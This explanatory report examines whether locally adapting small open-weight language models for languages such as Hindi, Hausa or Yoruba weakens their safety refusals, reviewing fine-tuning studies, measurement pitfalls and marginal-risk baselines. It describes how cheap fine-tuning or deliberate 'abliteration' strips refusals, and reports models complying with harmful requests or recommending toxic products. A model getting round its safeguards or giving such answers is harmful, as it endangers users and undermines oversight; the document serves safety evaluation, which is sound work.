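# Does safety loss in small, locally adapted language models add meaningful risk?

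## What has to be judged, and the two opposing views

Teams in many countries build language models for their own languages by taking a model that a large developer has made public, training it further on local text, and deploying or publishing the result. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the further training can weaken those refusals even when the team's data are harmless. Whether this adds enough risk to justify action depends on who uses the model, what they want from it, and what they could have used instead.

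A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. The models in question have between one billion and eight billion weights. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. Its upstream developer, the organisation that trained and released it, cannot recall copies and by default does not see how people use them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

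The upstream developer trains the model in stages. In the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up its languages and most of its abilities. A shorter stage then teaches it to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Safety training is part of this later stage. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model more often refuses requests for bomb instructions, for example, or responds carefully to questions about self-harm. These refusals come from a tendency in the weights, not from a separate rule or filter. In this report, "base model" means the model a local team starts from, which has already had its safety training, though engineers sometimes reserve the term for a model that has only finished the first stage.

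Local adaptation is further training that makes a base model work better in a particular language or country. Much of it is fine-tuning, which uses a comparatively small set of examples. The need is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training models, even if many people speak them.

Suppose a small team wants an assistant for Hindi speakers that runs on a cheap phone. It downloads Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, and fine-tunes it on a thousand everyday questions and answers in Hindi. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran nearly this experiment, after checking by hand that none of the thousand examples touched on safety. They gave the model 440 harmful requests in Hindi before and after fine-tuning. The compliance rate, the share of harmful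 test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 16.6% to 42.0%. Adaptation doesn't always have this effect. The smallest Qwen model in the same experiment refused more after fine-tuning, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that the SEA-LION models, tuned for Southeast Asia, gave safer answers in cultural scenarios than the models they came from. But the Hindi case is realistic enough to reason from. Suppose the team also publishes the weights.

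### Marginal risk

A compliance rate describes a model, and a funder or official has to decide about harm to people. The usual bridge between the two is marginal risk: the harm expected with the model available, minus the harm expected if people had only the alternatives. In symbols, with $H$ for the total harm of a given kind over some period,

$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{model available}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{only the alternatives}].$$

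Added risk is measured against the alternatives. It can be negative, for instance if people switch from a worse tool to the new one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that a high-level consensus had emerged that the risks of greater openness should be judged this way.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for measuring risk in absolute amounts, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The Hindi model's compliance rate more than doubled, but that is a relative change in a laboratory score. It could lead to almost no extra harm if hardly anyone misuses the model, or if those who do would have caused the same harm without it. A much smaller relative increase could be serious in a type of fraud that already reaches millions of people.

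Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. They wrote it for decisions about releasing open models in general. Applying it to a local adaptation is an inference and changes the question slightly, because the base model is already public and only the adapted version is new. The steps for the Hindi case are as follows.

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. One candidate is a fraudster with no programming skill who uses the assistant to write messages that pose as a customer's bank.
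2. Establish the existing risk. The team would need to know how many such messages Hindi speakers already receive and how fraudsters now produce them.
3. Establish the existing defences. These might include spam filters, warnings from banks and police work, and the team would have to ask how well each copes with Hindi.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The rise to 42.0% is not enough, because what counts is whether the fraudster gets more, better or cheaper messages with the adapted model than without it.
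5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. The team can build a guard model (a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones) into its own app, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The team might be assuming, for example, that fraudsters already have another tool that writes good Hindi, and the estimate would change if they did not.

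Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. The same paper worked through two examples. It found a low marginal risk for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of successful malicious use. It found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models could produce pictures of a chosen person, ran on a phone, and had already been used in real incidents. An official can therefore infer little about the risk from hate speech from a finding about scams.

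Such verdicts also go out of date. The cybersecurity verdict was about models from early 2024. Since then, OpenAI agents have broken into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as CBS News mentions in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The procedure has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also addresses only intentional misuse, so it leaves out people who are harmed when they ask an innocent question.

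### The view that little is added

The first view is that the lost refusals never prevented much harm. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that safety training is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because such a person can pay someone to fine-tune it away. They also say the open models already in circulation are more than sufficient for scams and disinformation. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term for a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. With so many available, one more small model that has lost some of its refusals by accident seems unimportant.

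A second argument is that refusals, even if they held, could not prevent some misuse without also blocking legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), give the example of phishing. A phishing email looks like an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They therefore place the defence in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. Basdevant, François and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), similarly treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system around a model, where a developer can add moderation that the model lacks.

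The models' limited ability also reduces the risk. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B never refused a prompt in Yoruba, and that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. A wrongdoer gains little from a model that complies but misunderstands the request. And if the base model refused nothing in the language, local adaptation could not have removed any refusals in it.

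The benefits of open weights are large compared with this small risk. Open weights let people improve models for languages that commercial developers neglect, keep sensitive data on local machines, and set their own standards for acceptable answers instead of accepting a foreign company's. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists adaptation to low-resource languages among the benefits of openness, though its rules cover only models near the frontier. US policy has so far also favored openness. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. CBS News reports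 that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

These proponents all discuss open models in general. Applying their reasoning to a one-billion-parameter Hindi assistant is an inference, but an easy one, because a weaker model should be less useful to the people they have in mind.

### The view that the risk is real

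The opposing view is that local adaptation can add risk by improving a model's command of the language as well as by weakening its safeguards. Someone who wants to defraud or inflame Yoruba speakers can find many uncensored models, but those models may not be good at Yoruba. If poor comprehension has kept measured harm low, a team that improves comprehension removes that protection, even if the compliance rate stays the same. This is also an inference, and it depends on local training producing fluency, which is not guaranteed. In the same Yoruba study, Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly despite having it in its training data. Where local training does succeed, the thousands of uncensored English-centred models are a weaker alternative than the first view supposes.

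Safeguards outside the model also can't compensate as easily in low-resource languages as they might in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that protection was markedly weaker in these languages, with few benchmarks for African ones in particular. One study in their review compared a guard model for Southeast Asian languages with LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model, and found that the regional model's rate of successful defence was 48% higher. This matters for the advice to put safeguards outside the model, because those safeguards must also be able to read the language.

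*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined internal activity in several models given harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, it found less than 10% of the refusal signal that English produced. According to *LSR* (2026), nobody had ever empirically verified the safety of these systems for West African languages, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. *BYOL* (2026), which presents a method for adding low-resource languages to existing models, says that merging the adapted model with the original helps preserve safe behaviour in English but is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

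The last argument for concern is that local teams will keep adapting the best open-weight model available, so a practice that is harmless with this year's small model will carry over to its successors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models consistently only 6 to 12 months behind the proprietary frontier, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence that they are safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has disputed the 70 companies' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both he and *Beyond the Binary* are concerned with advanced models, so their concerns apply to local adaptation only if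 local teams move to more capable models, as this argument predicts.

Neither side has a measurement that would settle the disagreement. *Open Technical Problems* lists the additional risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear.

### Three groups of users

The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish adversaries with skill or money, casual adversaries, and everyday users who encounter harm by accident, and local adaptation affects each group differently.

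Determined wrongdoers can strip the refusals from the base model themselves, so the drop in refusals in the Hindi case adds almost no risk from them. Better Hindi might still help them, so the argument about fluency mostly concerns this group.

Casual misusers are people like the teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different senders. They use products, as Narayanan and colleagues observe, and will not install and modify a model themselves. A refusal may be enough to make them give up. Whether the adapted model adds risk depends a good deal on the product it is built into. The lost refusals may have been the only barrier in an offline phone assistant, whereas an app with a guard model and user accounts still has others.

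Ordinary users who intend no harm are the group for whom the first view gives least comfort. Its standard reply, that bad actors have better tools, does not apply to someone who is not a bad actor. Narayanan and colleagues in fact locate the chief value of safety training here, in preventing accidental harm, and that is a reason to care when fine-tuning wears it down. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. (The model was GPT-OSS-20B, larger than those at issue here.)

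In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) asked ten models that handle Indonesian straightforward questions, with no tricks to get round safeguards. Harmful answers were especially common on misinformation, on region-specific topics such as religion and local custom, and in a category that includes mental-health crises and over-reliance on the chatbot. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model with eight billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to more than half of the misinformation questions. People might ask many of the questions in these categories in good faith. Hawkins and colleagues used requests that are adversarial by design, so the compliance rate in the Hindi case is only an indirect measure of the danger to people asking in good faith.

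## Measuring how much refusal the adaptation removed

The first step in judging a particular adaptation is to measure how many refusals it removed. Reading the training data is not a substitute, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Training on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it cost less than $0.20. Training on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also made the models answer more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller, as the same researchers explain in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

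Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, later tested whether models lose refusals because of the content of the data or because of retraining itself. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two such datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It lost far fewer refusals than when they trained it on the answers supplied with the datasets. New content therefore seems to be the main cause, and a team can hardly avoid new content when teaching a model a language.

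### How to run the comparison

The basic test is to send the same harmful requests to the base model and the adapted model and compare how often each complies. Making the comparison fair takes most of the effort.

1. Take the exact version of the base model that the adaptation started from, and run both models with the settings that users will get. One of these is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.
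2. Prepare the same harmful requests in English and in the local language. Native speakers read every translated request and rewrite those whose meaning has shifted.
3. Add harmless requests in both languages, to find out whether the adapted model still works.
4. Repeat the adaptation with at least three random seeds, and put the requests to each resulting model more than once. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the examples come.
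5. Sort each answer as a refusal, compliance or confusion. If another model does the sorting, native speakers check a sample of its verdicts against the original answers.
6. Report the rates before and after, for each language, with the spread across seeds.

Repeating the fine-tuning and the tests is tedious but hard to skip, because results vary between runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same English data, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, one model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Scores also varied when they repeated the same test on the same model, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The Llama models, at least, also complied more on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero.

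The number of requests sets a further limit on precision. If the compliance rate is $c_0$ before adaptation and $c_1$ after it, and each test uses $n$ requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c_0(1-c_0)+c_1(1-c_1)}{n}}.$$

In the Hindi case, with 440 requests, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the observed rise of about 25 points is far outside it. A change of 5 points would fall within the margin. The formula also leaves out differences between seeds, so a team can learn very little from a small change in a single run.

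Retraining with different random seeds shows a builder whether the same recipe will produce a model that behaves the same way next time. An official assessing one finished model can skip this step, because people will download only that copy.

The judge needs checking as well. The standard judge for SORRY-Bench, the public set from which the 440 requests come, is a language model. In English, its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hawkins and colleagues used software to translate the local-language answers into English for this judge. Native speakers accepted 99% of a sample of the translations from Hindi, but only 74% from Irish and from Tagalog. The researchers argue that a rough translation is usually good enough to show whether a model complied. That is plausible, and a team can test it for its own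 language by having speakers check some of the verdicts. Hawkins and colleagues do not describe such a check.

A translated test set, however accurate, covers only the harms that someone thought of in English. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) instead uses 5,717 requests written directly in Kazakh, in the style of children and teenagers and with references to life in Kazakhstan. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, refused 28.2% of them overall, and between 5.5% and 53.8% depending on the category. The paper concludes that English-only testing would have missed these gaps. Adding a few dozen requests written by local speakers to a translated set takes little work.

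### What happened in nine languages

The Hindi case comes from a larger experiment in which Hawkins and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They started with six base models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, one tiny and one small from each of the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They fine-tuned each on the same thousand harmless examples in English, Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish or Tagalog. With three seeds, two training lengths and some variations in settings, the experiment covered 357 models, including the six originals. Native speakers reviewed all 440 harmful requests in each language.

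The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $r$ is the inner dimension of the two matrices, and the ratio $\alpha/r$ scales the addition. The main experiments used a ratio of 8, which the researchers chose so that a thousand examples would be enough to change the model. That choice might have exaggerated the effect, so they repeated some of the experiments at a ratio of 2. The table gives the share of harmful requests in the fine-tuning language that the tiny models answered, averaged over three seeds.

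| Base model | Language | Before | After, main setting | After, gentler setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 13.2% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 23.0% | 13.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 42.3% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

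Gemma-3-1B became much more compliant at both training settings, and in Hindi the increase was about the same at both. Llama-3.2-1B's compliance roughly doubled in Portuguese. In Hindi, it rose slightly after gentle training (a change within the margin of error) and clearly fell after strong training. The two Hindi runs used the same data and differed in only one number in the training configuration. Qwen3-0.6B started out far more compliant than the other two models, and its compliance fell in every row.

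Testing only in English could have suggested that fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in other languages made it safer. The versions fine-tuned in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English than the original model did. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Across all the models, in about two-thirds of cases, fine-tuning and testing in another language produced a larger relative increase in compliance than doing both in English.

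Training on local-language data can also weaken refusal in English. After training on Hindi data, Gemma-3-1B complied with 76.8% of harmful requests in English, up from 30.2%. Training on English data raised the rate only to 65.5%. Testing only in the local language would therefore also miss some of the loss, particularly where users switch between the two languages.

The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters generally changed less than the tiny ones, so the fourfold rise in Portuguese is a worrying outlier. In a smaller experiment at the gentler setting, Llama-3.1-8B complied more in English after fine-tuning, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less. Larger size seems to reduce the effect without removing it, and model family matters at least as much.

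It would save a great deal of work if a team could predict the change from something easier to measure. General ability does not help much. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the variants of Gemma-3-1B that scored better also tended to comply more, while Llama-3.2-1B complied more as its score fell. Nor does the size of the change inside the model. Hawkins and colleagues recorded the internal activity $h$ that a model produces for 44 harmful and 44 harmless requests in English, and took the difference between the two averages,

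$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmless}],$$

as the direction that separates the two kinds of request. Then they measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts went with more refusals. The remaining two models showed no consistent pattern. For now, a team has to run the test.

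### Why a fall may not be an improvement

A low rate of compliance with harmful requests, such as the 4.8% that Qwen3-0.6B reached in Hindi, can mean that a model is safe or that it can no longer answer anything. To tell the two apart, Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models harmless requests in English. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B had become less likely to comply with those as well, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model was collapsing.

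Results from longer training support that reading. When the researchers increased training from one pass through the data to five, compliance with harmful requests frequently dropped to zero across the models, which they also attribute to a loss of ability. The fall in Hindi for Llama-3.2-1B at the strong setting may have the same cause, since gentler training did not produce it, but nobody has tested this directly.

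Gemma-3-1B showed the opposite pattern, the one expected from a loss of refusals. Its compliance with harmful requests in English rose sharply, while its compliance with harmless ones barely changed.

A builder who sees compliance with harmful requests fall should therefore check how the model answers harmless ones before concluding that it is safer. If it still answers them fluently and correctly, the improvement is probably real. If it repeats itself or ignores the question, the model is broken, and fixing it may bring the harmful answers back.

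### Longer training on local text

The nine-language results cover only part of what local teams do. The base models' developers list all nine languages as supported, so none was new to the models. Irish is the closest to a low-resource language, but native speakers judged 17% of its sampled training examples inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in every other language, so the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effect of bad data. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance in the local language rose more for languages with more text online (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). Models may lose fewer refusals in low-resource languages, or they may be too weak in those languages to comply. Results from nine languages, of which Irish has the least text online, are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

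The larger gap concerns the length of training. Many regional models get far more training than one pass over a thousand examples. Their builders resume the first stage of training, next-word prediction, on large amounts of local text, which is called continued pretraining. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian models SEA-LION v3.5, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3 were all made this way. *Sailor* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Sailor models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) were trained this way on 200 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

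Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how much refusal adaptation removes, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained copies of the open model OLMo 2, in its 7 and 13 billion parameter versions, on 200 million tokens of raw text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They then ran a suite of safety tests in English, where a higher score is safer. The average over the five languages fell from 0.851 to 0.797 for the smaller model and from 0.821 to 0.737 for the larger. The lowest score was 0.657, for the larger model trained on Hausa. OLMo 3, a newer model that they trained only on Igbo, fell only slightly, from 0.786 to 0.778.

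Training on raw text in another language, even text with no conversations in it, can weaken a model's safety in English. The average loss was moderate, but it may be an underestimate because the models also became worse at following instructions. On a test of precise instructions, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.675 to 0.456, so some of its safe answers may have been failed attempts to do what the request asked. The loss is partly avoidable. Yamaguchi and colleagues developed a method that identifies the weights most important for the model's existing abilities in English and uses this to choose which half of the network to freeze. With this method, the safety scores stayed at 0.850 and 0.805, and the models learned the new languages about as well as without it.

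These results don't show what happens to refusals in the local language. An earlier study, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), ran safety tests in seven local languages after training of this kind, but they covered truthfulness and toxic or hateful language and did not count refusals of harmful requests. The scale also differs, since Sailor's training was at least a thousand times longer than 200 million tokens.

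SEA-LION, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3 also went through a later round of instruction training in English and Southeast Asian languages, which might restore refusals or weaken them further. This later training may help explain the SEA-LION models' safer answers in cultural scenarios. Anyone assessing a model trained this way can't rely on a published figure and will have to test the model itself, ideally before and after the instruction training.

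### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

Most safety tests classify answers as either harmful or not harmful. A model that is weak in a language often replies in the wrong language, translates the request instead of responding to it, or writes something incoherent. Tests with only these two categories usually count such answers as safe.

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes preliminary results from a team of volunteers who ran into this problem with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model that Cohere built for communities to adapt. The volunteers wrote harmful requests that mix English with Hindi or with Romanian, the way many bilingual people write, and gave them to the unmodified model. A test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have counted 96% as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the requests, and another 30% of its answers were confused. After the volunteers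 fine-tuned the model on harmful English data, the confused share rose to about 45%.

These figures come from one model and from mixed-language requests that probably provoke more confusion than plain Hindi would. Still, they show how wide the uncertainty can be. The unmodified model complied with about 4% of the requests. If it learned to understand the requests it had not understood and complied with all of them, the figure would rise to 34%. If it refused them all, the figure would stay at 4%. The volunteers say they cannot predict which would happen.

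Local adaptation is meant to clear up exactly this kind of confusion, and that complicates the interpretation of every rise in compliance. Every answer is a refusal, compliance or confusion, so the three shares add up to one. If $\Delta$ stands for the change from before adaptation to after it,

$$\Delta\,\text{compliance} = -\,\Delta\,\text{refusal} - \Delta\,\text{confusion}.$$

A model can comply more because it refuses less, because it understands more, or both. Hawkins and colleagues used a judge with two categories, so the 25-point rise in Hindi may partly come from requests that Gemma-3-1B previously failed to understand. They raise a similar possibility, noting that compliance usually started lower in the local language than in English and that the models might be getting better at the local language. The English results suggest that lost refusals account for a good part of the change,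 since the original model could presumably understand the English requests and its compliance still more than doubled after Hindi training. How much of the Hindi rise comes from each cause is unknown.

More careful training might preserve refusals that the model lost during adaptation, but where the base model had only been confused, the team has to teach it to refuse those requests for the first time. In an extreme case of such confusion, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that an unadapted Qwen model seemed to refuse every harmful request in Hausa, but 96.2% of the refusals were of low quality because it could barely write the language.

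Compliance also covers answers that differ widely in harmfulness. Fraser and colleagues asked fine-tuned models for insults to throw at a mother-in-law over Easter dinner. One model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and another with a string of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, although a toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1 gave them 0.04 and 0.90. The researchers also found that a single model could respond to a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. Someone still has to read the answers to determine whether they would be useful.

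### Checklist of measurement errors

Readers can spot some of these errors in a published evaluation, but they can find others only by reading the answers or repeating part of the test.

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Testing in one language only | The evaluation gives a single compliance rate. A second test, in the other language, moves by a different amount or in the opposite direction. |
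| Leaving out harmless requests | Compliance falls steeply and nobody can say why. Ordinary questions get repetitive, empty or irrelevant answers. |
| Counting confusion as refusal | Many "safe" answers contain no refusal. They are in the wrong language, or they translate or repeat the request. |
| Relying on a single run | The results come without a range. Running the same test again shifts the rate by several points. |
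| Using different settings for the two models | The gap shrinks or disappears once both run at the same temperature and with the same instructions. |
| Translating the requests badly | Native speakers cannot tell what a request is asking for, or find that the translation has made it harmless. |
| Using only translated requests | The model does well on the translated set and poorly on requests that local speakers wrote themselves. |
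| Trusting an unchecked judge | Native speakers overturn many of the verdicts, and more of them in the local language than in English. |
| Treating compliance as harm | Answers that count as compliance turn out to be vague, wrong or useless to a wrongdoer. |

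## Comparing the adapted model with what people already have

A higher compliance rate indicates added risk only if someone can now do harm they could not do before, or can do it better, faster or more cheaply. A fraudster who already has a tool that writes good Hindi gains nothing from another that writes worse Hindi, however readily it complies. The baseline is the set of alternatives in the marginal-risk formula, and the same test result can indicate a large added risk or none, depending on which baseline is chosen.

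### What people could use instead

Someone who wants harmful text in a local language has at least five other sources.

- The unadapted base model, in the same language. It is free and already public. Comparing against it shows what the team's own training changed, so a builder should start here.
- Commercial chatbots. They usually write better than a model with one billion parameters, and scam operators already use them. The companies that run them can watch for misuse and close accounts.
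- Machine translation of English output. Anyone can take a text from an English-speaking model and put it through a free translator. This works better for plain messages than for abuse. When Lemofouet and colleagues built a safety dataset in Hausa, they found that machine translation softened harmful language, and human editors had to restore the original intent.
- Human writers. A fluent speaker knows the slang, the local names and the insults that hurt, and has no safety training to get round. The limit is cost. One person can write a convincing message in minutes, but ten thousand different ones would take months.
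- Openly hosted models whose refusals someone has removed on purpose, of which Hugging Face now has thousands, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

The right baseline for a given person is the best alternative that they can get and know how to use. An organised group can pay writers, while a teenager probably has a phone and a free chatbot. Someone who needs text in a language they do not speak cannot tell whether what they get is any good.

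### How little the base model may refuse

In some languages, the base model already refuses few harmful requests, so adapting it can remove few refusals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, the August 2026 study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, looked at models with seven or eight billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote each request to fit local life. The study's main measurement is of the models' internal activity as they finish processing a request, before they generate any text.

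As Hawkins and colleagues did, the researchers took the difference in average activity between harmful and safe requests in English as a direction, $v_{\text{en}}$. They computed the same difference $v_{\ell}$ for each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{v_{\ell}\cdot v_{\text{en}}}{v_{\text{en}}\cdot v_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%.$$

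A model that separated harmful from safe requests in Hausa exactly as it does in English would score 100%. A score of zero means the difference in Hausa has no component in the English direction. A negative score means harmful requests in Hausa shift the model's activity slightly in the opposite direction. The scores are for the corrected translations, at a middle layer of each model.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
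|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili kept more than 10%. The versions rewritten for local life scored within about three points of the translations, so unfamiliar cultural references do not explain the loss.

A score near zero shows that the pattern that marks a harmful request in English is mostly missing, but not what the model will write. Native speakers who read the answers found that models with similarly low scores behaved very differently. Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Qwen2.5 corrupted the Amharic script, and in Twi it often switched to French, Wolof or Yoruba. A wrongdoer could use Mistral's answer but not Qwen2.5's. The score is still somewhat related to behaviour, since Llama also refused somewhat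 better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

The researchers tried to strengthen that connection by computing how likely the models were to produce any of a set of standard refusal phrases, and the average was about 1%. This fits with the models almost never refusing, but the measure misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language, and a model that has broken down will also score low. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the internal measurements. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, changes in a similar direction did not reliably predict changes in compliance. Refusals in the language therefore still need to be tested directly, and a weak signal is a good reason to do so.

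In Lemofouet and colleagues' Hausa study, the unadapted Qwen model that seemed to refuse everything scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness on 200 harmless requests. When the researchers asked it how to steal candles from a shop, it described the shop, and the judge counted that as safe. When they asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet), it answered in Chinese. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across ten African languages. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their command of the language was too poor, and the researchers call this "incidental non-assistance" to distinguish it from refusal.

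Adaptation can't remove much refusal from a base model like this, but it can add a great deal of ability. In the Hindi case it could do both, because Gemma-3-1B complied with few harmful requests before adaptation. A team therefore has to measure how often its base model refuses such requests before it can say what its training added.

### Commercial chatbots in the same languages

Commercial chatbots also seem to refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, though the evidence is weaker than the reported figures make it look. *LSR*, a benchmark published in March 2026, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the matching requests in English, but about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

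With 14 requests, a single answer moves the rate by seven percentage points, so the order of the four languages means little. Two faults in the comparison with English probably exaggerate the drop. The English requests were blunt, while the local ones used a pretext such as folklore or historical drama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of framing. The program that sorted the answers also searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would probably have counted a Yoruba refusal of 20 words or more as compliance. The benchmark documents one harmful answer in each language, which shows that Gemini could fail in this way but not how often.

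*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives more dramatic figures. It puts harmful output at 1% in English and 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, where the models' ability to follow instructions also falls by 20 percentage points. Both figures come from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), who tested GPT-4 in *The Language Barrier*. The position paper also cites that study for its opening claim about GPT-5 in Javanese, but the study appeared in January 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

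Shen and colleagues also state figures for low-resource languages, 35% for harmful answers and 80% for following instructions, that are higher than their results for the separate languages, which average about 30% and 74%. Their nine comparison languages included Chinese and Spanish but not English. GPT-4 itself classified the answers, and the researchers could not afford a proper human check. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figures need independent replication. The 35% is also too old to use as an estimate of how often current chatbots give harmful answers.

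The way Shen and colleagues measured is more useful than the numbers. They sorted answers to harmful requests as harmful, harmless (the model refused) or irrelevant, and reported two rates. One is the harmful share of the relevant answers. The other is the relevant share of all answers. Multiplied together, they give the harmful share of everything the model wrote:

$$\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}}\times\frac{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}}{\text{all}}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{all}}.$$

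For GPT-4 in Hausa, the rates were 32% and 76%, so about 24% of all its answers were harmful.

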